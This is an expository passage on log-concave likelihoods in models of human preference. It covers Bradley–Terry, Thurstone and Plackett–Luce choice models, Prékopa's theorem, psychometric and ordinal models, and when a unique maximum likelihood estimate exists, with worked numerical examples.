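# Log-concave likelihoods and robust inference of human preferences

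## What does it mean for a likelihood to be log-concave?

Preference inference uses people's choices to estimate what they want. Psychologists began using it in the 1920s to place weights, handwriting and opinions on numerical scales. Economists later applied it to travel and shopping, and developers of language models now use it to train their systems on human judgments of which of two responses is better. The method has hardly changed. An analyst writes a probability model of how a person chooses, then looks for the preferences that would make the recorded choices most probable.

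That search climbs a function called the likelihood. A likelihood is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, which means roughly that the logarithm's graph never bends upwards. The search then cannot stop at a false peak. If the graph also bends downwards sharply enough, small faults in the data or in the model of the person shift the result only a little.

### One person and two answers

Suppose a person compares two answers to a question, A and B, on ten occasions and picks A seven times. A learner, which may be a statistician or a program, must recover t, the amount by which A is better than B in this person's eyes. To do so it needs a link function: a function F such that the person picks A with probability F(t). Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, require that F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so that swapping the order of the two items makes no difference.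 Once the learner has chosen F, the probability of a particular sequence of seven As and three Bs is

L(t) = F(t)⁷ · (1 − F(t))³.

The likelihood is this expression as a function of t, with the record of answers held fixed. Its logarithm, 7 log F(t) + 3 log(1 − F(t)), is the log-likelihood, a sum with one term per answer. Both peak at the same value of t, the maximum likelihood estimate. Here this is where F(t) = 0.7, so the estimate depends only on the observed share and the F that the learner assumes.

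F usually comes from a random utility model, in which the person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. In the notation of *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026), the person prefers a to a′ when r(a) + ε(a) > r(a′) + ε(a′), where r is the reward function, a numerical score that represents what the person wants, and ε is the noise. F(t) is the probability that the difference between the two noise terms is less than t.

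The noise can be interpreted in more than one way. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from a single observer who judges the same pair differently from one occasion to the next. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) treats the noise as variation in people's private utilities around a shared public one. The formulas are identical, but in the second interpretation t describes a population.

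### Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce

Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. If the two options have average values μ_A and μ_B and independent noise with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the variances add, and

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, both standard deviations equal one unit. The difference in value is then 1.4142 times the normal deviate that matches the observed share. For seven picks in ten the deviate is 0.524 and the difference 0.74. Thurstone did not count normality as an assumption about a single observer: the scale is an artificial construct, spaced so that the judgements come out normal. For a group of judges it is an assumption, and Thurstone said so.

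The Bradley–Terry model replaces Φ with the logistic function:

P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λ_A − λ_B)), with λ = log π.

The first form uses positive "strengths" π, and the second uses values λ that can be any real number. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In the 2023 paper, F denotes the inverse function, which maps probabilities to differences. Under this model, seven picks in ten give an estimate of log(7/3), or 0.85. Thurstone's 0.74 is on a different scale because the spread of the noise sets the unit.

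The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to larger menus. A person who faces a set S of options picks option i with probability

P(i from S) = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_k), where the sum runs over all k in S.

A full ranking is a series of such picks, each from the options that remain. The probability of the order A, B, C is therefore e^a/(e^a + e^b + e^c) times e^b/(e^b + e^c), where a, b and c are the values of A, B and C. Removing an option rescales the probabilities of the others without changing their ratios, a property known as Luce's choice axiom.

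Both logistic models follow from noise with a Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^−g). *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives a short derivation. If ξ is Gumbel noise, e^−ξ follows an exponential distribution, the distribution of waiting times for events that occur at a constant rate. For each option, e^−(r + ξ) is then a waiting time with rate e^r, and the option with the highest r + ξ has the shortest waiting time. Because the waiting times are independent, each option's is the shortest with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Plackett–Luce formula.

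*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models pervasive in the stage of training that fits a reward function to human preferences. In the standard procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe, a labeller picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and developers fit the reward function to many such choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the usual training loss as maximum likelihood for a two-option logistic choice model.

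All three models depend only on differences in value, so adding the same constant to every option's value changes no probability. The overall level is therefore not identifiable, meaning that different levels give the same distribution of data. Analysts fix the level by convention. Zeng and colleagues treat the reward of one reference option as known, while Shah and colleagues make the values sum to zero.

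### The shape of the curve

Draw the log-likelihood as a curve over t, mark any two points on it and join them with a straight line. The function is concave if the line never rises above the curve, wherever the two points lie. In symbols, g is concave if

g(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≥ θ g(x) + (1 − θ) g(y)

for all x and y and every θ between 0 and 1. A positive function p is log-concave if log p is concave. For continuous functions it is enough to check midpoints, as Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, do for probability densities. Undoing the logarithm turns the midpoint check into a test on p itself:

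p(t)² ≥ p(t − h) · p(t + h) for every t and h.

For the logistic link with t = 2 and h = 1, the left side is 0.776 and the right side is 0.696, so the inequality holds for these values.

A log-concave function need not be concave. The normal bell curve is convex in its tails, but it is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward parabola. The curve f(t) = 1/(1 + t²) has a single peak but is not log-concave. It fails the test f(t)² ≥ f(t − h)f(t + h) at t = 3 with h = 2, where the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.019.

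Log-concavity, unlike having a single peak, is always preserved when the likelihoods of several answers are multiplied. Log-likelihoods add up over answers, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so if every answer has a log-concave likelihood, the whole record does too. A product of unimodal functions, which have a single peak or a single connected flat top, may not be unimodal. For example, the curve 1/(1 + t²) has one peak, but the product of two copies centred at −3 and 3 has two peaks.

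Where log p has a second derivative, log-concavity means that this derivative is never positive. Its negative is the curvature. A function p is strictly log-concave if the line joining any two points on the graph of log p lies strictly below the graph between them, which rules out straight stretches. It is strongly log-concave if the curvature is at least some constant c > 0 everywhere or, equivalently, if −log p(t) − (c/2)t² is convex, meaning that its negative is concave. With several unknowns, the bound must hold in every direction. No choice model can meet it in the direction that raises all values equally, so strong log-concavity makes sense only after the analyst has fixed the overall level of the values.

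In the logistic case, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), so the first derivative of log F(t) is 1 − F(t) and the second is −F(t)(1 − F(t)). The curvature is therefore F(t)(1 − F(t)). It is the same for log(1 − F(t)), so it doesn't depend on which answer the person gave.

| Value difference t | Probability of picking A | Curvature per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
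| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The curvature is always positive, so the logistic likelihood is strictly log-concave. But the curvature approaches zero as preferences grow stronger, so no positive constant c bounds it from below on the whole line, and the likelihood is not strongly log-concave there. Shah and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model strongly log-concave because they consider only a bounded range. They assume that every item's value lies between −B and B, and they measure differences in units of the noise scale σ. With B = 1 and σ = 1, no difference exceeds 2 and the curvature is at least 0.105. With B = 2.5 and the same σ, the minimum curvature is 0.007.

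Log-concavity also depends on which variable the likelihood is written in. Suppose B's strength is fixed at 1 and the Bradley–Terry model is written in terms of A's strength π. The log-probability of picking B is then −log(1 + π), which is convex in π. So the likelihood is log-concave in the value λ but not in the strength π = e^λ, even though the model and data are the same. Below, "log-concave" means log-concave in the preference parameters, except when it describes a noise density.

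### Log-concave noise and log-concave likelihoods

Many papers state the condition for the noise instead. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) assume that the noise in human feedback has a log-concave distribution, which they call a standard assumption. To recover a ranking from the feedback, their algorithms need an upper bound on the noise's variance but not its exact distribution.

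A noise density and a likelihood are different functions. The density f describes how often the noise takes each value. The likelihood of one answer is an area under that density, F(t) if the person picked A and 1 − F(t) if the person picked B. For logistic noise, f = F(1 − F), so log f is the sum of the two log-likelihoods and has twice the curvature of either. Saumard and Wellner's figure for the density is therefore 2F(1 − F), and applying it to choices would overstate the information in each answer by a factor of two.

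Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, prove that if a density is log-concave, the areas under it, F and 1 − F, are log-concave too. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, prove the corresponding result for whole rankings. The converse is false, because F and 1 − F can both be log-concave when the density is not. Dümbgen, Kolesnyk and Wilke (2015), in *Bi-Log-Concave Distribution Functions*, study distributions for which log F and log(1 − F) are both concave, which is exactly the condition needed for the likelihood of a choice between two answers to be log-concave. One of their examples is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −δ and δ. In their numerical experiments, both logarithms were concave up to δ = 1.34, but not from 1.35 on. At 1.34 the density already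 has two humps, so it cannot be log-concave. Evidence that people's noise is not log-concave therefore does not show that the likelihood of their choices is not log-concave.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Claims that a log-concave likelihood makes inference robust conflate three kinds of stability, and log-concavity has to be judged against each separately.

An estimate can be stable under resampling, meaning that it would come out much the same if the same person answered again. In the running example, eight picks of A instead of seven would have moved the logistic estimate from 0.85 to 1.39, so ten answers give little of this stability. More answers help. For links with enough curvature over the relevant range, Shah and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate by a quantity proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The bound assumes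 that the learner has the right F.

We drop that assumption when we study stability under a slightly wrong human model. A model is misspecified when it doesn't match how the human actually answers. Pooling people's answers is a common source of misspecification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that one score fitted to comparisons from many different evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference".

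A standard measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If a person picks A with probability p and the model gives A probability q, it is

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only when p = q. For more than two options the sum has one such term per option. As answers accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches a constant minus this divergence. Maximum likelihood thus settles on the version of the model nearest to the person in KL divergence, even if no version is right.

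The logistic and normal links can both reproduce any observed share for a single pair of options, but they disagree when the learner extrapolates to another pair. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, each 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that they will prefer A to C with probability 0.845, and Thurstone's Case V predicts 0.853. Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the two fits are usually very similar. But if both shares are 99%, the predicted chance of picking C over A is about one in 10,000 under Bradley–Terry and one in 600,000 under Thurstone.

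A small divergence can also come with a large error in the preferences. Moving from p = 0.7 to q = 0.8 gives a divergence of 0.028 and shifts the logistic value difference by 0.54. Moving from 0.99 to 0.9999 gives a divergence of 0.036, which is only slightly larger, but shifts the value difference by 4.6. The curvature between the two points explains the gap, and any bound on the error that a wrong human model can cause depends on it.

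The last kind of stability is resistance to a few grossly wrong answers, such as a misclick or a guess by someone who never read the options. If a person splits a hundred answers evenly, flipping one of them moves the logistic estimate by 0.04. If the split is 99 to 1, flipping one of the 99 moves it from 4.6 to 3.9. Concavity can work against the learner here. The slope of a concave function can only fall or stay level as t grows, so the downward pull of a single B answer never weakens as A's estimated lead increases, even as that answer becomes absurd. With the logistic link, the pull levels off at 1. With a normal link whose noise on the difference has standard deviation 1, the pull is 2.4 at a lead of 2 and 5.2 at a lead of 5, and it keeps growing. For absurd answers to have no effect, the likelihood would have to flatten out far from its peak, and a function with that shape is not log-concave.

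## Which models of choice and response are log-concave, and why?

The logistic link has a simple second derivative, so checking its log-concavity takes a line or two of algebra. Most choice models are harder to check. For example, when a person ranks five options and the noise is normal, the probability of the ranking is a multiple integral with no closed formula to differentiate. A theorem about integrals covers both cases. If the noise has a log-concave density of known shape, the likelihood of a choice or a ranking is log-concave in the values.

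### Prékopa's theorem

Let f(x, y) be log-concave in x and y jointly, which means along every straight line in the combined space, including diagonal ones. Integrating over y gives a function of x, h(x) = ∫ f(x, y) dy. Prékopa proved in *On logarithmic concave measures and functions* (1973) that h is also log-concave. The result still holds if y is restricted to a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Saumard and Wellner call the theorem a centrepiece of the subject and note that several mathematicians reached it independently at about the same time.

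The proof compares three slices of f. Fix two values of x and their midpoint, and write f₁(y), f₂(y) and f₃(y) for the slices at the two ends and in the middle. Joint log-concavity gives

f₃((u + v)/2) ≥ √( f₁(u) · f₂(v) ) for all u and v.

For h to pass the midpoint test, the area under the middle slice must be at least √(I₁I₂), where I₁ and I₂ are the areas under the end slices. When y is a single variable, one can prove this by matching points on the two end slices. Let u(s) be the point with a share s of the area under f₁ to its left, and let v(s) be the corresponding point for f₂. As s increases, u moves at speed I₁/f₁(u) and v at speed I₂/f₂(v). Their midpoint moves at the average of the two speeds, which is at least their geometric mean, √(I₁I₂/(f₁f₂)). The height of f₃ at the midpoint is at least √(f₁f₂), so the area under f₃, which grows at a rate of speed times height, grows at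 a rate of at least √(I₁I₂). As s runs from 0 to 1, the total area therefore reaches at least √(I₁I₂). With several y variables, one can integrate them out one at a time.

Joint log-concavity in x and y matters because a function that is log-concave in x for each fixed y can lose that property when integrated over y.

### From noise to choices and rankings

In a single comparison, let t be the lead of A over B and ε the noise in that difference, with log-concave density f. The person picks A when t + ε > 0. The points (t, ε) that satisfy this inequality form a half-plane, which is convex, so the function equal to f(ε) inside the half-plane and zero outside it is jointly log-concave. Integrating out ε preserves log-concavity and gives the probability of picking A at each t, so that probability is log-concave in t.

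Larger menus and rankings need more inequalities. A person picks A from a menu when A's value plus noise is at least that of every other option, and produces the ranking A, B, C when A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's. Each inequality is linear in the values and the noise together, so if one draw of noise produces the ranking under one set of values, and another draw produces it under a second set, the average of the two draws produces it under the average of the two sets. The combinations of values and noise that produce the ranking therefore form a convex set, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

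Azari Soufiani and colleagues state the result for rankings in their Theorem 1. They assume that each option's noise is independent and has a fixed shape, so only the average values are unknown. If every noise density is log-concave, the log-likelihood of any set of rankings is concave in those values. The options can have different noise distributions. For example, one may have normal noise with a small variance and another normal noise with a large variance, as long as the analyst knows both variances. A corollary covers normal noise with fixed variance, which gives Thurstone's model, and Gumbel noise with fixed shape, which gives Plackett–Luce. The paper's introduction also lists Cauchy noise, but this is an error because the Cauchy density, proportional to 1/(1 + t²), fails the midpoint test.

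Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that normal noise fitted an election dataset and a set of sushi rankings better than Plackett–Luce, as long as the sample was not too small. Fitting the normal model still takes a lot of computation despite its concavity, and they had to approximate the integrals by simulation. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, avoid the large integrals by breaking each ranking into pairs and multiplying the pair probabilities. They also prove that integrating out one variable preserves strict log-concavity, so noise with a strictly log-concave density gives strictly log-concave pair probabilities.

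The noise on two options may be correlated, provided the analyst fixes the correlation beforehand. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) treats each answer as a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, in the space of noise values. Changing the preferences slides the faces without tilting them. The paper's theorem requires only that the noise have a positive, strictly log-concave joint density and that the region be described without redundant faces.

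Incomplete rankings also have log-concave likelihoods. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, consider a user who gives two items two stars and a third item one star. The ratings place both items above the third but don't rank them against each other. The likelihood is a sum over all the rankings that agree with the ratings, and it stays log-concave because the combined event is still defined by a list of linear inequalities. However, the sum can have a huge number of terms, since the number of such rankings may grow faster than exponentially with the number of items.

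Log-concavity can fail for a different kind of incomplete record. Suppose three options have Gumbel noise and the record shows only that B came either first or last. If the options have equal values, this has probability 2/3. The probability rises towards 1 if B is much better than the others, and also if B is much worse. The likelihood therefore falls and then rises as B's value increases, which a log-concave function cannot do. The noise values that put B first and those that put B last form two separate regions, and their union is not convex.

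### Conditional logit and the size of the curvature

With Gumbel noise, the choice probabilities have an explicit formula, and a direct proof of log-concavity also gives the amount of curvature. Economists call this Plackett–Luce choice formula conditional logit. Each option j has measured attributes x_j, such as price and travel time, and its value is the weighted sum V_j = β·x_j, where β holds the unknown weights. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) credit Daniel McFadden with interpreting such models as utility maximisation. Under that interpretation, it is natural to let a product's price affect only that product's value.

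If the person picks option i, the log-likelihood is

β·x_i − log Σ exp(β·x_j), where the sum runs over the menu.

The first term is linear in β and has no curvature. The second is minus a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Its derivative is Σ p_j x_j, the average attributes x̄ when each option has its choice probability p_j as its weight. The second derivative is

Σ p_j (x_j − x̄)(x_j − x̄)ᵀ,

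the covariance matrix of the attributes under those same probabilities. A variance cannot be negative in any direction, so log-sum-exp is convex and the log-likelihood is concave. Bierlaire attributes the result to McFadden's 1974 work and states the condition it depends on: utility must be linear in the parameters.

Suppose three bus services differ only in fare, at 1, 2 and 4 euros. If the traveller ignores price (β = 0), each service has probability 1/3 and the variance of the fares is 1.56, which is the curvature from one choice. If β = −1, the traveller picks the cheapest bus 71% of the time and the curvature falls to 0.44. If all fares were equal, the curvature would be zero at every β, because the choice would not depend on how the traveller weighs price. With two options, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in fares, which is the logistic link's F(1 − F) rescaled.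 The curvature of a Plackett–Luce ranking is a sum of these covariance matrices, one for each successive pick.

### Test items and ratings

Psychometrics uses models of the same form for tests and questionnaires. In the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability F(θ − b), where F is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a person on one side and an item on the other. On an opinion survey, θ would be the person's attitude and b the strength of the statement they are asked to endorse. The log-likelihood is jointly concave in the abilities and difficulties because it depends only on the differences between them.

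The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination a, which measures how sharply an item separates people just above its difficulty from people just below. The probability becomes F(a(θ − b)). When earlier testing has fixed a and b, the argument is linear in θ, and the log-likelihood is concave in ability with curvature a²F(1 − F). An item with a = 2 supplies four times the curvature of one with a = 1 for a person whose ability matches its difficulty. (The three-parameter model, which gives everyone some chance of guessing correctly, can lose log-concavity even when the item parameters are known.)

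The likelihood is not log-concave when ability and discrimination are estimated together. Set b = 0 and suppose the person answers wrongly. The probability of that answer is 0.047 both at a = 1 and θ = 3 and at a = 3 and θ = 1, but it is 0.018 at the midpoint, a = 2 and θ = 2. A log-concave function can never be lower at a midpoint than at both ends. Log-concavity fails because the product aθ is linear in either factor alone but not in the two jointly. A learner that gives each labeller k an unknown sensitivity a_k, and sets the probability of preferring A to F(a_k(r_A − r_B)), has the same kind of product in its likelihood. So does the stereotype model, a model for ordered answers in which a category's score multiplies the person's predictor. Sablica and colleagues include the stereotype model when the scores are fixed and exclude it when they are estimated.

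Ratings on a scale of, say, one to five call for a cumulative link model. The person perceives η + ε, where η is the underlying value, and reports category k if the total lies between the cutpoints α_{k−1} and α_k. The probability is

G(α_k − η) − G(α_{k−1} − η),

where G is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (2012) cites John Pratt's 1981 proof that a log-concave noise density makes the log-likelihood concave jointly in the cutpoints and the regression coefficients behind η. Prékopa's theorem gives a short route to the same place, since "above one cutpoint and below the next" is a pair of linear inequalities. The graded response model, in which a person gives a rating of at least k with probability F(a(θ − b_k)), belongs to this family. It is log-concave in the ability and the thresholds when a is known, and it fails in ability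 and discrimination for the same reason as the two-parameter model.

A log-concave likelihood requires stronger assumptions about the noise for ratings than for pairwise choices. The two-humped mixture of normals centred at −1.34 and 1.34 gives a log-concave likelihood for pairwise choices, but not always for ratings. The probability of a middle rating is the area under the noise density between two cutpoints, so if the cutpoints are close together, it rises and falls with the density. With this mixture, a category 0.1 wide has probability 0.016 when it sits over the dip and about 0.020 when it sits over either centre, so one such rating gives a likelihood with two peaks.

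Allowing ties turns a comparison into a three-point scale. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) includes strict log-concavity in the value difference in its definition of a pairwise model. One of its examples is the Rao–Kupper model, which extends Bradley–Terry to ties. In effect, the person declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold c. If c = 1 and the two options are equally good, a tie has probability 0.46 and a curvature of 0.39, compared with 0.20 for a win by either side. The average curvature per answer is 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a forced choice, so an honest "about the same" helps the estimate if the analyst knows c. The paper also covers a model in which people report the size of the difference as a number with normal error. Its curvature is 1/σ² everywhere, so it is strongly log-concave in the difference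 over the whole line, unlike the logistic likelihood.

### Operations that keep the property

Multiplying log-concave likelihoods of independent answers gives another log-concave likelihood, even when the answers are a mix of rankings, ratings and pairwise choices that depend on the same values. Weighting an answer by a positive number, such as counting it twice, also preserves log-concavity because it only rescales that answer's log-likelihood.

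Multiplying a log-concave likelihood by a log-concave prior, which describes what the learner believed before seeing the answers, gives a log-concave product. A normal prior with variance τ² adds curvature of 1/τ² in every direction, including the one that raises all values equally, so the product is strongly log-concave even if the likelihood alone is not strongly so.

A change of parameter does not always preserve log-concavity. Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, shows that a log-concave function stays log-concave when its argument is replaced by a linear expression, with or without a constant. A concave replacement also preserves log-concavity if the original function is increasing, as does a convex one if the function is decreasing. Zou's version corrects an earlier statement by Bagnoli and Bergstrom, who took for granted that the function increases.

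A preference learner needs the likelihood to be log-concave for both picks of A and picks of B. The probability of picking A increases with A's lead and the probability of picking B decreases, so the rule guarantees log-concavity for both answers only if the function substituted for the lead is both concave and convex, which means linear. The value log π is concave in A's strength π, so writing the Bradley–Terry likelihood in strengths breaks log-concavity only for picks of B.

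Losing concavity this way need not create false peaks, because strengths and values correspond one to one, so any peak in one set of coordinates is a peak in the other. Changing coordinates can also restore log-concavity in some models with unknown noise. If a rating scale has known cutpoints α_k but unknown noise scale σ, the likelihood depends on (α_k − η)/σ, which is not linear in η and σ but is linear in 1/σ and η/σ. The likelihood is log-concave in those two parameters.

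### Operations that can destroy it

A sum of log-concave functions is not always log-concave. Zou explains that adding two single-peaked curves with different peaks may produce a curve with two peaks. Averaging over distinct types of people also sums such functions, so the result may not be log-concave. Suppose A's lead is t + 5 for half a population and t − 5 for the other half. With the logistic link, a random member picks A with probability 0.500 at t = 0, 0.538 at t = 2.5 and 0.750 at t = 5. The value at t = 2.5 is too low to pass the midpoint test for log-concavity.

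Some averages over a hidden variable preserve log-concavity. The mixed logit model lets the weights in a conditional logit vary from person to person as b + η, where b is the population mean and η is normal. If the analyst knows the covariance of η, the unknown b enters only through the sum b + η. The integrand is then jointly log-concave in b and η, so by Prékopa's theorem the average over η is log-concave in b. This also holds for several choices by the same person. If the spread of η is also unknown, it multiplies the hidden variable, and the argument no longer applies.

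Nested logit groups options that share unmeasured features, so two bus lines would be in one group and a car in another. Each group has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, which is lower when the noise within the group is more correlated. As long as λ is fixed, the log-probability of a choice is a linear term minus convex terms built from log-sum-exps, so it too is concave in the values. Probit models, which use normal noise and allow any pattern of correlation, are also log-concave in the values as long as the covariance matrix is fixed.

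If we estimate λ, the spread or the correlation, the likelihood depends on a value divided by an unknown quantity. The examples below hold the value fixed and vary only the unknown quantity, in equal steps. If the likelihood were log-concave, the square of the middle probability would be at least the product of the outer two.

| Model and unknown | Probability of the answer | At three equally spaced points | Middle squared | Product of ends |
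|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested logit, λ = 0.2, 0.6, 1 (choice within a group) | F(1/λ) | 0.993, 0.841, 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.726 |
| Mixed model with normal noise, spread s = 0, 0.5, 1 | Φ(−2/√(1 + s²)) | 0.023, 0.037, 0.079 | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |
| Probit, correlation ρ = 0, 0.4, 0.8 | Φ(0.5/√(2 − 2ρ)) | 0.638, 0.676, 0.785 | 0.457 | 0.501 |

None of the three models is log-concave. Analysts use them because they describe people more accurately, by allowing for closer competition between similar options or for differences in taste. Analysts can keep both this realism and log-concavity only if they learn the noise structure from another source.

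| Model | Unknown parameters | Log-concave? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Values | Yes | Logistic noise on the difference |
| Bradley–Terry | Strengths π | No | Value is a curved function of π |
| Thurstone, variances known | Average values | Yes | Normal noise of fixed shape |
| Plackett–Luce, conditional logit | Values, or weights on attributes | Yes | Log-sum-exp is convex |
| Rasch | Abilities and difficulties | Yes | Only differences enter |
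| Two-parameter logistic | Ability, items known | Yes | Argument is linear in ability |
| Two-parameter logistic | Ability and discrimination | No | The two multiply each other |
| Cumulative link, log-concave noise density | Cutpoints and coefficients | Yes | Each rating is a pair of linear inequalities |
| Graded response, discrimination known | Ability and thresholds | Yes | A cumulative link model |
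| Graded response | Ability and discrimination | No | The two multiply each other |
| Nested logit, λ known | Values | Yes | Linear term minus convex terms |
| Nested logit | Values and λ | No | Values divided by λ |
| Mixed logit, normal weights, covariance known | Mean weights | Yes | Prékopa's theorem |
| Mixed logit | Mean weights and spread | No | Spread multiplies the hidden variable |
| Probit, covariance known | Values | Yes | Normal density is log-concave |
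| Probit | Values and covariance | No | Values divided by an unknown noise scale |
| Several distinct types of people | Values | Not in general | Sum of curves with different peaks |

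## When does log-concavity give one best estimate?

Every local peak of a log-concave likelihood is global, but the likelihood may not have a peak. If a person picks A over B on all ten occasions, the logistic log-likelihood is 10 log F(t), which is strictly concave and keeps rising as t grows, so no finite t maximizes it. A learner that reports one best estimate relies on four conditions: every local peak is global, there is only one peak, a finite peak exists, and the parameter is identifiable. Concavity of the log-likelihood guarantees the first, and strict concavity rules out a second peak. Existence and identifiability also depend on which comparisons the person made, and existence depends on the outcomes of those comparisons.

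### Why concavity rules out false peaks

Let ℓ be a concave log-likelihood. Suppose that x is a local peak and that some other point y is higher. For every θ between 0 and 1,

ℓ((1 − θ)x + θy) ≥ (1 − θ)ℓ(x) + θℓ(y) > ℓ(x).

As θ shrinks toward 0, the point on the left gets arbitrarily close to x, but ℓ is still higher there than at x, so x is not a local peak. If ℓ is strictly concave, it also cannot have two peaks of equal height, because ℓ would be higher at their midpoint.

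A log-likelihood that is concave but not strictly concave can have more than one best estimate, but these estimates always form a convex set. Azari Soufiani and colleagues use this to show that if no two items tie in any of these estimates, they all give the same ranking.

If a log-likelihood is not concave, the estimate may depend on where the search starts. *New iterative algorithms for estimation of item functioning* (2023) deals with test-item models whose log-likelihood is not strictly concave. These models' likelihood equations may have several solutions, each a local maximum, so the analyst needs good starting values.

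### Three items and a missing win

Suppose a person prefers A to B in three of four trials and B to C in three of four, and never compares A with C. Write u for A's lead over B and v for B's lead over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-likelihood is

3 log F(u) + log(1 − F(u)) + 3 log F(v) + log(1 − F(v)).

The likelihood peaks where F(u) and F(v) both equal 3/4, so each lead is ln 3, or about 1.10. A's lead over C is then 2 ln 3 = ln 9, so the model predicts that the person would pick A over C with probability 0.9, even though the person never compared the two.

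If we delete B's one win over A, the terms in u reduce to 3 log F(u), which keeps rising as u increases, from −0.020 at u = 5 to −0.00014 at u = 10. The estimate of B's lead over C is still 1.10, but the estimate of A's lead goes to infinity. An optimiser will still return a number, but only its stopping rule determines what that number is.

Such records are common in small samples. If the true leads are ln 3 and each pair is compared four times, there is a 54% chance that at least one pair gives a unanimous result, in which case no finite estimate exists. With sixteen comparisons per pair, the chance is 2%.

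### The win graph

For any number of items, the win graph has an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten at least once. The graph is strongly connected if the arrows lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. Newman (2022) recounts in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* that Zermelo proved the Bradley–Terry likelihood has a single peak if the win graph is strongly connected and the overall level is fixed. In 1957 L. R. Ford stated the condition in terms of groups. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Ford's theorem was about strengths, and Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) extend it to values in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*.

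Azari Soufiani and colleagues extend the condition to other random utility models with noise of fixed shape. To see why it is necessary, suppose one group has won every comparison against the rest. Raising all the values in that group by the same amount leaves comparisons within each group unchanged and makes every result between the groups more probable. The likelihood can therefore always be increased, so it has no maximum.

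The three-item example shows why the condition is sufficient. If all three values are equal, each of the eight answers has probability 1/2 and the log-likelihood is 8 log(1/2), so any peak must be at least this high. No answer can add more than zero to the log-likelihood, so each answer must have a probability of at least 1/256 at a peak. B's single win over A therefore limits A's lead over B to ln 255, or about 5.54, and C's single win over B also limits B's lead over C to ln 255. In a strongly connected win graph, such limits add up along the arrows and bound every difference in value. A finite peak therefore exists even without concavity, because a continuous function reaches its maximum on a closed, bounded region.

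A unique finite estimate may not exist even if the comparison graph, which joins every pair that the person compared, is connected. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes this point and adds that one can check Ford's condition only after the answers are in. An analyst planning a study can at best make a unique finite estimate likely. Han and colleagues give conditions under which one eventually exists with probability one as the number of items grows. Roughly, the best item must not be so far ahead of the worst that upsets become too rare for the number of comparisons.

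Analysts often drop items to make the comparison graph strongly connected. Newman's data on dominance among vervet monkeys originally covered 66 animals, but three were removed for this reason. In preference data, this practice would remove any option that a person always picked or always rejected, and those may be the options the person cares about most.

In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) keep every item and report fitted probabilities instead of values. If arrows lead both ways between two items, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from i to j, the probability that i wins is 1. If they lead neither way, the data don't determine the probability. In the example with B's win deleted, the fitted probabilities are well defined even though A's value is not. A beats both B and C with probability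 1, and B beats C with probability 0.75.

The Rasch model obeys the same rule if a correct answer counts as the person beating the item and a wrong answer as the item beating the person. Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, credit Fischer (1974) and Haberman (1977) with the necessary and sufficient condition for a unique finite estimate. Someone who answers every item correctly has no finite ability estimate, and an item that everybody gets wrong has no finite difficulty estimate. Missing answers make it less likely that a unique finite estimate exists. One education dataset they cite has 393,656 people and 10,000 items, but only 2.6% of the possible responses. They prove that a unique finite estimate exists with probability approaching one as the numbers of people and items grow together, provided that abilities and difficulties stay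 within a bounded range. The result holds even when each person's chance of answering a given item is almost as low as the level at which the graph linking people to the items they answered becomes disconnected.

### Separation in models with features

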